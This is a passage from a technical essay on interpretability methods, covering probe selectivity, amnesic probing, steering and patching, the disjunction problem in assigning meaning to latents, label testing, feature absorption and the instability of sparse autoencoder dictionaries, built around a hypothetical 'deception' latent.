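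Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). They may have been more accurate simply because individual words were easier to recognise from the first layer.

Control tasks rest on the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this after testing a method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, but a different test had suggested the opposite. The random tags depend on which word is present, and the model's activations also carry that information, so a high control score can partly reflect the activations.

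Researchers still use control tasks, which Barez and colleagues present as a standard baseline. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will restore the correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the labels' link with position and broke any other. All 50 real probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Position alone therefore can't explain the result, but other differences between activations at the same position still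 could.

Even a perfectly selective probe would not show whether the model uses the property it detects. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by training models on tasks that did not require a particular grammatical property (tense, the number of the subject or the number of the object). Probes recovered the property about as well from these models as from models whose task required it. This remained true when the models learned their word vectors from scratch, so the result did not depend on pretrained vectors. A network can evidently retain information about its input that its task does not require.

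Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), the philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein criticised the idea that if a classifier can decode information from brain activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They called this idea the decoder's dictum. The classifier may be using information that the brain itself does not use.

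Baker and colleagues describe stronger evidence, using the example of the fusiform face area, a region of the visual system. Activity there carries information about whether someone is looking at a face. Electrical stimulation of the region also makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Interpretability researchers can run the same kinds of experiment on a network far more precisely.

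### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information from BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

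The results below are for BERT's final layer when the input includes the word BERT has to predict. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. All scores are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
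| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect the start of a phrase from BERT's representations far better than guessing, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy much more than removing random directions did. When they gave BERT back the fine-grained part-of-speech tags and retrained the output step, accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%, which suggests that most of the damage came from losing the tags.

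Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction. They studied only six properties, so they could have detected only a strong correlation, and the phrase-boundary result is more convincing evidence. The experiment was also less informative for grammatical dependencies because the method deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting that many random directions reduced word-prediction accuracy to 12.3%.

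Whether a model uses a piece of information also depends on the task and the location in the model. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, removing information about where phrases start lowered its accuracy at predicting the word from 57.7% to 56.9%, a slightly larger drop than in the random control. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case the information in the final layer could be left over from that earlier use.

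### Steering beyond the natural range

Steering tests whether a model responds to a direction at all. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found with an SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). The latent was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times the observed maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

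This shows that the direction can drive the model. It doesn't show that the direction does so on ordinary text, where the latent never gets anywhere near that value. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the gap. Suppose a latent's activation $f$ lies between 0 and 10 on ordinary text, and that the only later neuron connected to it computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f - 30)$$

On ordinary text the neuron always outputs zero, so the latent has no effect on anything the model does. If researchers set $f$ to 100, the neuron outputs 70 and the model's answers may change dramatically. The steering experiment succeeds even though the model never uses the latent on ordinary text.

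Strong steering can also weaken everything else in the activation. Most language models rescale an activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. If the original activation has length 100 and researchers add a perpendicular vector of length 300, the total length becomes about 316, so rescaling leaves the original content with less than a third of its usual strength. Some of the change in behaviour may then come from lost information about the rest of the prompt.

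The bridge experiment is still better evidence than these possibilities might suggest. A random push of the same size would be more likely to make the chatbot produce nonsense than claim to be a particular bridge, so the later layers must connect this direction with the bridge in some way. It is still unclear whether that connection affects the model's output at ordinary strengths.

### Ablation and patching at natural values

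Researchers can close much of this gap by keeping their interventions within the range that occurs on real inputs. A simple step is to steer at several strengths, including values the latent reaches without steering. If a latent normally peaks at 10 and the behaviour changes only when it is steered to 50, the model probably doesn't rely on it for that behaviour.

Ablation gives more direct evidence because it tests whether the value the model itself computed was contributing to the output. Subtracting an SAE latent's contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activation mimics the latent being inactive, as it is on most tokens. Ablating a probe direction requires more care. If projections normally lie between 40 and 50, setting the projection to zero is as unnatural as strong steering, and replacing it with its average would be a fairer test.

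An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret because, as Harding notes, backup mechanisms in later layers may compensate for the missing information. Harding suggests also checking the layers in between by applying the model's final output step to each one and observing how the provisional prediction changes.

Patching avoids artificial values because it uses only values that occur on actual inputs, as Geiger, Harding and Icard note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). Suppose a chat model is given one story in which a dealer hides from a customer that a car was in an accident, and another in which the dealer admits it. The model is then asked whether the customer now believes something false, and it answers yes for the first story and no for the second. Researchers replace the latent's activation in the first run with its value from the second.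 If the answer changes to no, the model's answer depended on a difference in the latent that occurs on ordinary text.

As Harding points out, this still assumes that the model represented the second story correctly and that the two stories differ only in the property of interest. The combination of values may also be unnatural, even though each value is natural by itself. Patching one direction can activate a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs, a problem called the patching illusion.

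The researchers in the imagined case have shown that their latent is active on lies and that adding its direction produces more lies. To establish premise 1, they would also need to show that ablating the latent on ordinary prompts makes the model worse at recognising or telling lies, and that random changes of the same size impair it less. Patching between matched stories would further strengthen the evidence.

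### When the latent is wrong

Suppose a customer writes that a dealer swore on his children's lives that a car had never been in an accident, and that an independent inspection confirmed this. The dealer told the truth. It would be misrepresentation if the deception latent were strongly active anyway and the model warned the customer that the dealer had lied.

Harding's test reduces the latent's activation to a level typical of honest statements while preserving as much other information as possible. If the model then treats the dealer as honest, the latent caused the mistake. If the warning stays the same, the mistake probably had another cause. If the latent is active but the model never treated the dealer as dishonest, the model made no mistake, and the researchers may have given the latent the wrong label.

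Information alone cannot separate these cases. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who puts on glasses that flip their view from left to right. Their visual system still carries as much information about an object's position as before, since anyone who knew about the glasses could work out the position from its signals. But the person reaches to the wrong side. Explaining the error requires looking at how the rest of the system uses those signals.

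Philosophers disagree about whether representation requires the possibility of error. Harding includes it among the conditions for representation because misrepresentation is supposed to explain why a system fails. Yetman leaves it out, objecting that a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation and fail with an accurate one. For example, a driver who only uses highways can navigate perfectly with a map that gets every other street wrong, and someone who holds an accurate map upside down will keep getting lost.

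These examples show that an accurate representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. But Harding requires only that a representation can be wrong, and both maps meet that requirement. The requirement also excludes states that merely correlate with something. If someone sees smoke and wrongly infers a fire, the error is in their inference, not in the smoke.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) sets stricter conditions for the kind of representation that theories of cognition try to explain. The system's use of a state must be sensitive to what the state is about, and a mismatch must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. Harding's test may not meet these conditions, because the researcher chooses the task and the standard for a good output. The standard could instead come from the model's training,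 but Harding notes that language models are trained in several stages with different objectives.

Even calling the latent's response to the dealer an error assumes that the latent stands for deception. If it stands for emphatic denials, the response was correct, and if it stands for "deception or anything that resembles it", its responses could hardly ever be errors. This is a version of what philosophers call the disjunction problem.

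## Which property a latent or probe direction stands for

Suppose the deception latent is active on lies and on some fiction, such as a short story in which a fictional narrator describes his childhood. The story deceives nobody, so this activity is an error if the latent stands for lies, but not if it stands for "lies or fiction". Both descriptions fit the same activations, so we cannot tell which is correct from any record of when the latent is active. Premise 2, that the information concerns deception and not a correlate of it, depends on which description is correct.

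Jerry Fodor raised this disjunction problem in 1987 against theories on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that dogs normally cause but that a horse can also cause in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and nobody can mistake a horse for a dog. The theory also leaves open which link in the causal chain the state is about, since the dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina all help to cause it. A language model adds further links, so the deception latent could stand for lies, descriptions of lies, or words such as "alibi" and "pretended".

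### What could fix the content

Fodor's own solution kept the causal theory but added an asymmetry. Horses would stop causing the dog state if dogs stopped causing it, but dogs would still cause it if horses stopped. On this view, the latent stands for lies if its response to fiction depends on its response to lies and not the other way round. Researchers could look for this by fine-tuning two copies of the model, one to suppress the response to lies and one to suppress the response to fiction. They would then check whether each copy keeps the response that wasn't targeted. The result would be hard to interpret because fine-tuning rarely changes only what it targets.

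Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed teleological theories, in which a state instead represents what it has the function of indicating. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why evolution preserved hearts. The comparable history for a network is its training. Researchers would examine copies of the model saved while the direction was forming, to find which texts it helped the model predict. If nearly all the improvement came from lies, the direction's function would be to indicate lies, and its response to fiction would be a side effect.

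Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models, particularly those fine-tuned on human feedback, have the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires. Their argument is about whether a model's internal states can be about the world at all. Even if they can, we would still not know whether a particular state is about lies alone or about both lies and fiction.

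Fodor objected in 1990 that a state's function doesn't determine what the state represents. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses this objection in connection with AI. The usual example is a frog that snaps at flies. If every small, dark, moving thing in its pond is a fly, "catching flies" and "catching small, dark, moving things" describe the same evolutionary success. Training has the same limitation. If lies and fiction called for the same predictions throughout the training text, training rewarded a response to both.

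Theories based on history have another odd consequence. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of a person. On the classical teleological view, this "Swampman" has no contentful states, because it has no history. By the same reasoning, a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights would represent nothing, even though all probes and interventions would give the same results on both. Landau and Keren describe the philosopher Nicholas Shea's more relaxed theory, in which functions can also come from design and learning. On this theory, Swampman's states would acquire content once it had interacted with its environment and learned from feedback.

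According to consumer-based theories, what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. For a direction in a network, that means how the later layers use it. Suppose activity along the direction leads the model to infer that somebody has a false belief and to treat the speaker's other claims as unreliable. The later layers are then using it as a sign of lying, and its activity on the short story is an error, because those inferences would be wrong there. If the activity instead leads the model to predict made-up names and places, the direction stands for something more like invention, which lies and fiction share.

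This approach seems the most useful for interpretability, because researchers can intervene on a finished model but often have no access to its training history. Landau and Keren likewise conclude that working out what a language model represents requires a mechanistic analysis of how its components use one another's outputs. But the approach doesn't guarantee a single answer, because one later layer may use the direction to track false beliefs while another uses it to choose a narrative style.

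### A probe trained on correlated properties

Researchers can also introduce ambiguity through the texts they use to train a probe. Suppose a model represents deception and persuasion along perpendicular axes. A text's activation is $(a, b)$, where $a$ is $+1$ for deceptive texts and $-1$ for honest ones, and $b$ is $+1$ for persuasive texts and $-1$ for the rest. Half the training texts are deceptive, half are persuasive, and the correlation between the two properties is 0.8, so $a$ and $b$ agree in 90% of the texts.

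Among the deceptive texts, the average of $b$ is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. The mean activation is therefore $(1, 0.8)$ for deceptive texts and $(-1, -0.8)$ for honest ones, and the difference of means is

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^- = (2, 1.6)$$

This vector is parallel to $(1, 0.8)$, so it lies $\arctan(0.8) \approx 39$ degrees from the deception axis. The probe's direction therefore mixes two properties that the model represents separately.

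The probe's accuracy barely reveals the problem:

| Text | Share of the training texts | Projection on the probe's direction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deceptive and persuasive | 45% | 1.41 |
| Deceptive but not persuasive | 5% | 0.16 |
| Honest but persuasive | 5% | −0.16 |
| Honest and not persuasive | 45% | −1.41 |

A threshold at zero classifies every text correctly. A more realistic version of the example adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each coordinate. The probe is then still 96% accurate on new texts from the same source, close to the 98% that the true deception axis would achieve. But its accuracy falls to 62% on texts where deception and persuasion do not coincide.

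Steering would not expose the mixture either. Adding one unit of the probe's direction moves the activation 0.78 along the deception axis and 0.62 along the persuasion axis, so the model may lie more and also become pushier. Researchers who measure only lying will mistake this direction for the model's direction for deception, because it both detects and controls deception.

Changing the fitting method does not remove this risk. In the earlier example with truth and an unrelated property, the difference of means found the right direction and logistic regression did not. Here, without noise, the difference of means misses the right direction but logistic regression finds it, because the boundary with the widest margin is exactly perpendicular to the deception axis. With noise, logistic regression also tilts towards persuasion, because persuasion is useful evidence whenever the deception reading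 is unclear.

Balancing the data is a better remedy. If half the deceptive texts and half the honest texts are persuasive, the difference of means becomes $(2, 0)$. But researchers can only balance properties they have thought of, and some correlations arise by chance. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property grows as models get larger.

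Balancing also cannot separate properties that the model does not separate. If deception and persuasion occurred together throughout the model's training, it may have learned one direction for both. A balanced test would then show the direction responding to honest sales pitches as well as lies, and researchers should give it a broader label.

### Labels drawn from the strongest examples

The texts that most activate an SAE latent cannot confirm its label, because the labeller chose the label to fit them. If ten of these passages all contain lies, the label "deception" will fit them whether the latent responds to lies, excuses, or tense conversations.

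A better test uses fresh texts on which the latent is strongly active, and it can show that such texts involve deception. However, it misses any deceptive texts on which the latent is inactive, and it leaves out weaker activations, which may have other causes.

The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading about what it represents. In an early study, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and recorded the activation of each neuron in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking objects out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had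 used only one collection would have confidently given the neuron a label that depended on which collection they used.

To check how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so the patterns were mostly real. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets of top examples for randomly chosen directions. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

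Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction will therefore tend to resemble one another, even if the direction has no consistent meaning. Some directions may still have a consistent meaning. For a small share of the neuron-word pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. The results also concern neurons and random directions in an old model, whereas SAEs are meant to find cleaner units. But researchers commonly label SAE latents by the same method, reading the text that activates them most.

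*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys ways of testing a label. One method, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, has a model predict activations from the label. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons they labelled in GPT-2 XL scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Feldhus and Kopf point out that even a high score may partly reflect the predicting model's skill at matching patterns.

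A label's score also depends on the texts used to test it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of the text. A random sample will probably contain neither. The incomplete label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, because the predicting model correctly answers "inactive" every time.

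### When the latent is inactive on texts its label covers

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for the opposite failure, where a latent is inactive on text that has the property its label names. They studied spelling because it is easy to check whether a word starts with a given letter. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B prompts asking for a word's first letter, and compared Gemma Scope SAE latents with linear probes trained on the same activations.

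One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on all such words and nothing else. But it was inactive on "short", although a probe classified the word as starting with S and the model could spell it. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

The decoder direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation on "short" was about five times the main latent's typical activation, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the component along the probe's direction from the "short" latent, so the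 latent had absorbed the information about the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a general property has direction $f_1$, a specific one has direction $f_2$ at right angles to it, and the specific property never occurs without the general one. If each has its own latent, a text with both properties activates two latents with value 1, for a total of 2. Now let the specific latent's decoder direction become $f_2 + \delta f_1$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. The general latent then only needs an activation of $1 - \delta$, and the reconstruction remains perfect:

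$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

If $p$ is the probability that both properties are present and $q$ the probability that only the general one is, the expected total activation of the two latents is

$$p\,(2-\delta) + q$$

This falls as $\delta$ rises, so full absorption has the lowest loss. The proof allows the decoder column to grow longer, which many SAEs don't. But even with columns of length one, full absorption needs a total activation of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ on texts with both properties, which is less than 2.

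The experimental results were consistent with the proof. In a toy model with four properties, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but showed absorption once one occurred only together with another. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more of it. Their measure counts absorption only when the main latent is completely inactive and one absorbing latent has a much larger effect than any other, so it probably misses many cases.

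Absorption matters for the deception latent because deception also comes in specific kinds. If the SAE has a latent for insurance fraud, that latent may absorb the general deception direction, leaving the "deception" latent inactive on a passage about a faked burglary. Examples of other lies that strongly activate the "deception" latent would not reveal this gap. The chat model may still have recognised the deception, so the inactive latent would not show that the model had made a mistake.

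The "starts with S" latent is also an example of the disjunction problem. Its encoder detects something like "starts with S and is not 'short'", while its decoder adds the direction for "starts with S". A causal theory based on what activates the latent supports the awkward description that excludes "short", and a consumer-based theory based on what later layers receive supports the simpler "starts with S".

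Chanin and colleagues needed a list of words with known first letters, and most latents have no comparable set of known answers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) devised a test that needs neither known answers nor a label in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They collected 15 texts on which a latent was active and had the language model GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it is active.

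The test covered 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Automated scoring rated the labels of 1,347 of them as highly accurate, with scores of at least 0.9. Yet 82 of the 1,347 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. These low scores don't seem to be due to poor imitations among the generated texts. Human judges compared new texts with a latent's known examples without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

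Only about 6% of the well-labelled latents had such low sensitivity, which suggests that most labels of common latents generalise to similar texts. Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million latents, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. These figures may be too favourable, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and latents that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. Those two filters removed 79% of the latents sampled from the million-latent SAE.

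### Latents with the largest share of activation

An average over latents can hide problems in the most important ones. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 latents. They ranked the latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation of all latents on a token. A language model wrote a label for each latent. They then gave a judging model the label and three texts on which the latent had low, medium and high activation, and asked it to order the texts by activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

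The judging model ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Zhang and Wang interpret this as evidence that dominant latents are more often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The gap is small and was not statistically significant for two of the seven SAE designs. A lower score could also mean only that a latent is harder to describe. But Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern without a judging model in 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, where dominant latents were more likely to be active outside a single concept.

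Zhang and Wang also found that dominant latents were more redundant. They counted two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. But dominance measures a latent's share of the SAE's activation, and a large share does not guarantee a large effect on the model's output.

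In an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, a small open model, one latent in a redundant pair is active around the word "the" and the other around possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but they were active together on only 7. Labels based on these texts would suggest two different grammatical concepts. But the decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to a set of test prompts raised the model's score for the same target word by a similar amount. A label that describes only the contexts in which each latent is active would miss this similarity in their effects.

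### What better labels leave open

A defender of labels could accept all these findings and reply that researchers should write better labels. If "deception" turns out to be too broad, they can try "lies told for personal gain" and test the new label on new texts. Scientists routinely revise hypotheses, and a poor first label doesn't show that a latent has no meaning.

Better tests do help. Zhang and Wang took 80 artificial latents and gave each a correct label and a wrong one that swapped its high and medium activations. Their ordering test scored the correct label higher for all 80, while tests that checked only whether a latent was active did so for at most 22. Feldhus and Kopf also describe tests that steer a model with a latent and check whether the output fits the label, which would help with cases such as the redundant pair. The reply works well against the BERT illusion and insensitive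 latents, since new texts exposed those problems.

Predictive accuracy works less well against the disjunction problem. Researchers could keep refining a latent's label until it matched every recorded activation, and end up with "deception, except insurance fraud, and also some short stories". Under that label, none of those activations would count as an error. To keep the simpler label "deception", researchers have to treat the exceptions as errors, and predictive accuracy gives them no reason to do so. They would have to appeal to what the direction does in later layers or to why training produced it.

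Sometimes that evidence won't decide between two labels either. If training never rewarded the model for separating lies from fiction, and every later layer handles them the same way, then "lies" and "lies or fiction" may be equally good descriptions. Labels also depend on how finely researchers want to divide concepts. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that the evidence for a label depends on this choice, the test texts, and the models that write and judge the labels.

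Biologists face the same indeterminacy. They say that a frog detects prey even though they haven't settled whether its brain represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Interpretability researchers can make similarly limited claims by naming the alternatives they have ruled out. If a direction responds to unpersuasive lies but not to honest sales pitches, and later layers use it to track false beliefs, this supports the claim that it stands for deception rather than persuasion. Researchers would need a separate test to rule out fiction.

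## Whether a sparse autoencoder finds one latent for each concept

Even if further tests support the label "deception", the imagined latent could be one of several objects that fit the label equally well. Premise 3 is that there are no such alternatives. Part of this premise is easy to test with SAEs, because researchers can train more of them on the same activations, varying the number of latents, the random starting values or the amount of training data, and compare the results. If the latent is the model's own unit for deception, a similar latent should appear in most of these SAEs, and it should not break down into smaller units.

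### Canonical units

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic conjectured that a large enough SAE might find a network's "true features". Leask and colleagues made this idea precise by defining a canonical set of units as one that is unique (no alternative set would do as well), complete (nothing necessary is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

A set can meet some of these requirements and not others. A list of chemical elements without gold is incomplete, and a list that includes water is not atomic. The grid lines on a map are not unique, because a rotated grid would locate every town equally well.

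Premise 3 is mainly about uniqueness, but the other two requirements also matter. An incomplete dictionary may lack a latent that fits deception better than the one the researchers found. If a latent has parts, the model may use the parts and not the whole.

### Stitching latents between SAEs

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues compared their eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which range from 768 to 98,304 latents, each twice the size of the one before. They added the contributions of latents from a larger SAE to a smaller SAE's output, a procedure they call stitching.

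If adding the latent improves the stitched SAE's reconstruction of activations, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the stitched SAE represents the same information twice. The latent is then a reconstruction latent, and it should replace latents in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

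There are too many combinations of latents to test, so Leask and colleagues compared each latent in the larger SAE with the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. They called the latent novel if the cosine similarity was below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. They added the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. Then they linked each reconstruction latent to all the similar latents in the smaller SAE, and in each linked group replaced the smaller SAE's latents with the larger one's. This turned the SAE with 768 latents into the one with 1,536, and they continued up to 12,288. Adding and replacing latents both improved reconstruction on average.

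Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. One of these novel latents is active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error is 0.59 higher on text where this latent is active than on other text, while the larger SAE's is 0.29 higher.

The smaller SAEs are therefore incomplete, and there is little reason to think the largest is complete. The average error fell with every doubling in size, from 2.72 for the smallest SAE to 1.14 for the largest.

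Many reconstruction latents were finer versions of latents in the smaller SAE. Interpretability researchers call this feature splitting. In an earlier example from Anthropic, one latent was active on base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded characters.

Splitting alone is not a strong objection to the identification claim. People have concepts of deception, fraud and perjury, and a model could also have both the general concept and the specific ones. The problem arises when a larger SAE has latents for fraud and perjury but lacks the smaller SAE's latent for deception in general. Researchers who trained only one of the two SAEs would then reach opposite conclusions about whether the model has a general concept of deception, depending on which one they trained.

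### The parts of the "Einstein" latent

Stitching also revealed some latents in the larger SAEs that feature splitting cannot explain. Each closely resembled several different latents in a smaller SAE, as if it combined them.

Leask and colleagues looked for parts inside latents by training a meta-SAE. A meta-SAE rebuilds another SAE's decoder directions, rather than activations, from a few directions of its own, called meta-latents. They trained theirs on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them for each direction.

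The decoder direction of one original latent, which is active on mentions of Albert Einstein, decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check whether such decompositions make sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own label from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

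The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from the ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. So latents in the large SAE are roughly combinations of latents in the small one.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from similar people. A model that represented Einstein only as a famous German scientist would have difficulty distinguishing him from Max Planck, who also fits that description.

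Decomposing a direction into parts also doesn't show that the network computes with those parts. Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in many ways, and the later layers may not respond to these particular parts separately. One could test this by removing the "Germany" part from the model's activations on sentences about Einstein. If the model could then no longer give his nationality but still identified him as a physicist, it would be using that part as a unit.

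### Why the sparsity penalty favours compounds

Leask and colleagues explain the compound latents with an example about coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). It gives each of these six properties its own direction of length one, all at right angles to each other. Every input shows one coloured shape, and both of its properties have strength 1. The activation for a blue square is then

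$$x = d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$$

An SAE with six latents can give each property its own latent. Two latents are active on a blue square, each with value 1, for a total activation of 2. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one latent for each combination. The decoder direction of the "blue square" latent has length one, so it must be $(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$, and an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds $x$ exactly:

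$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}} = d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the compounds reduce the total activation from 2 to about 1.41. As with absorption, the sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine compounds over the six simple latents. In a Top-k SAE, the advantage of a compound is that it frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

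The size of the dictionary determines whether there is room for compounds. Representing 100 colours and 100 shapes takes 200 latents if each colour and shape has its own, but 10,000 if each combination does. This would explain why Leask and colleagues found compounds especially in their larger SAEs.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the network uses $x$. Suppose one later neuron responds to $d_{\text{blue}}$ regardless of shape, and another responds to $d_{\text{square}}$ regardless of colour. The network then treats colour and shape as separate units. But the "blue square" latent would still be active for every blue square and for no other input, its label would pass every test on new examples, and steering with it would make the network treat its input as a blue square.

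The example depends on colour and shape always having the same strength. If blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5, a single compound latent must still give both the same strength. The best value is 0.75 for each, which leaves a squared error of 0.125. Training therefore favours compound latents most when their parts occur together and in fixed proportions.

### Retraining from a different random seed

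Two SAEs can also differ when they have the same size and training data, because training starts from random values determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Each had about 32,000 latents and saw the same text in the same order, so only the seed differed.

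The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match the latents of the two SAEs. They used an algorithm that pairs the latents one-to-one to maximize their average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

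By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. In a typical SAE among the nine, about 35% of the latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting which texts activate it. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on word fragments. A researcher who had trained only the first SAE could easily have taken this latent for a unit of the model.

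The fraction of shared latents fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents, so larger SAEs do not seem to converge on a single set. The fraction rose with longer training and was higher for ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty than for Top-k SAEs.

### Stable and unstable latents

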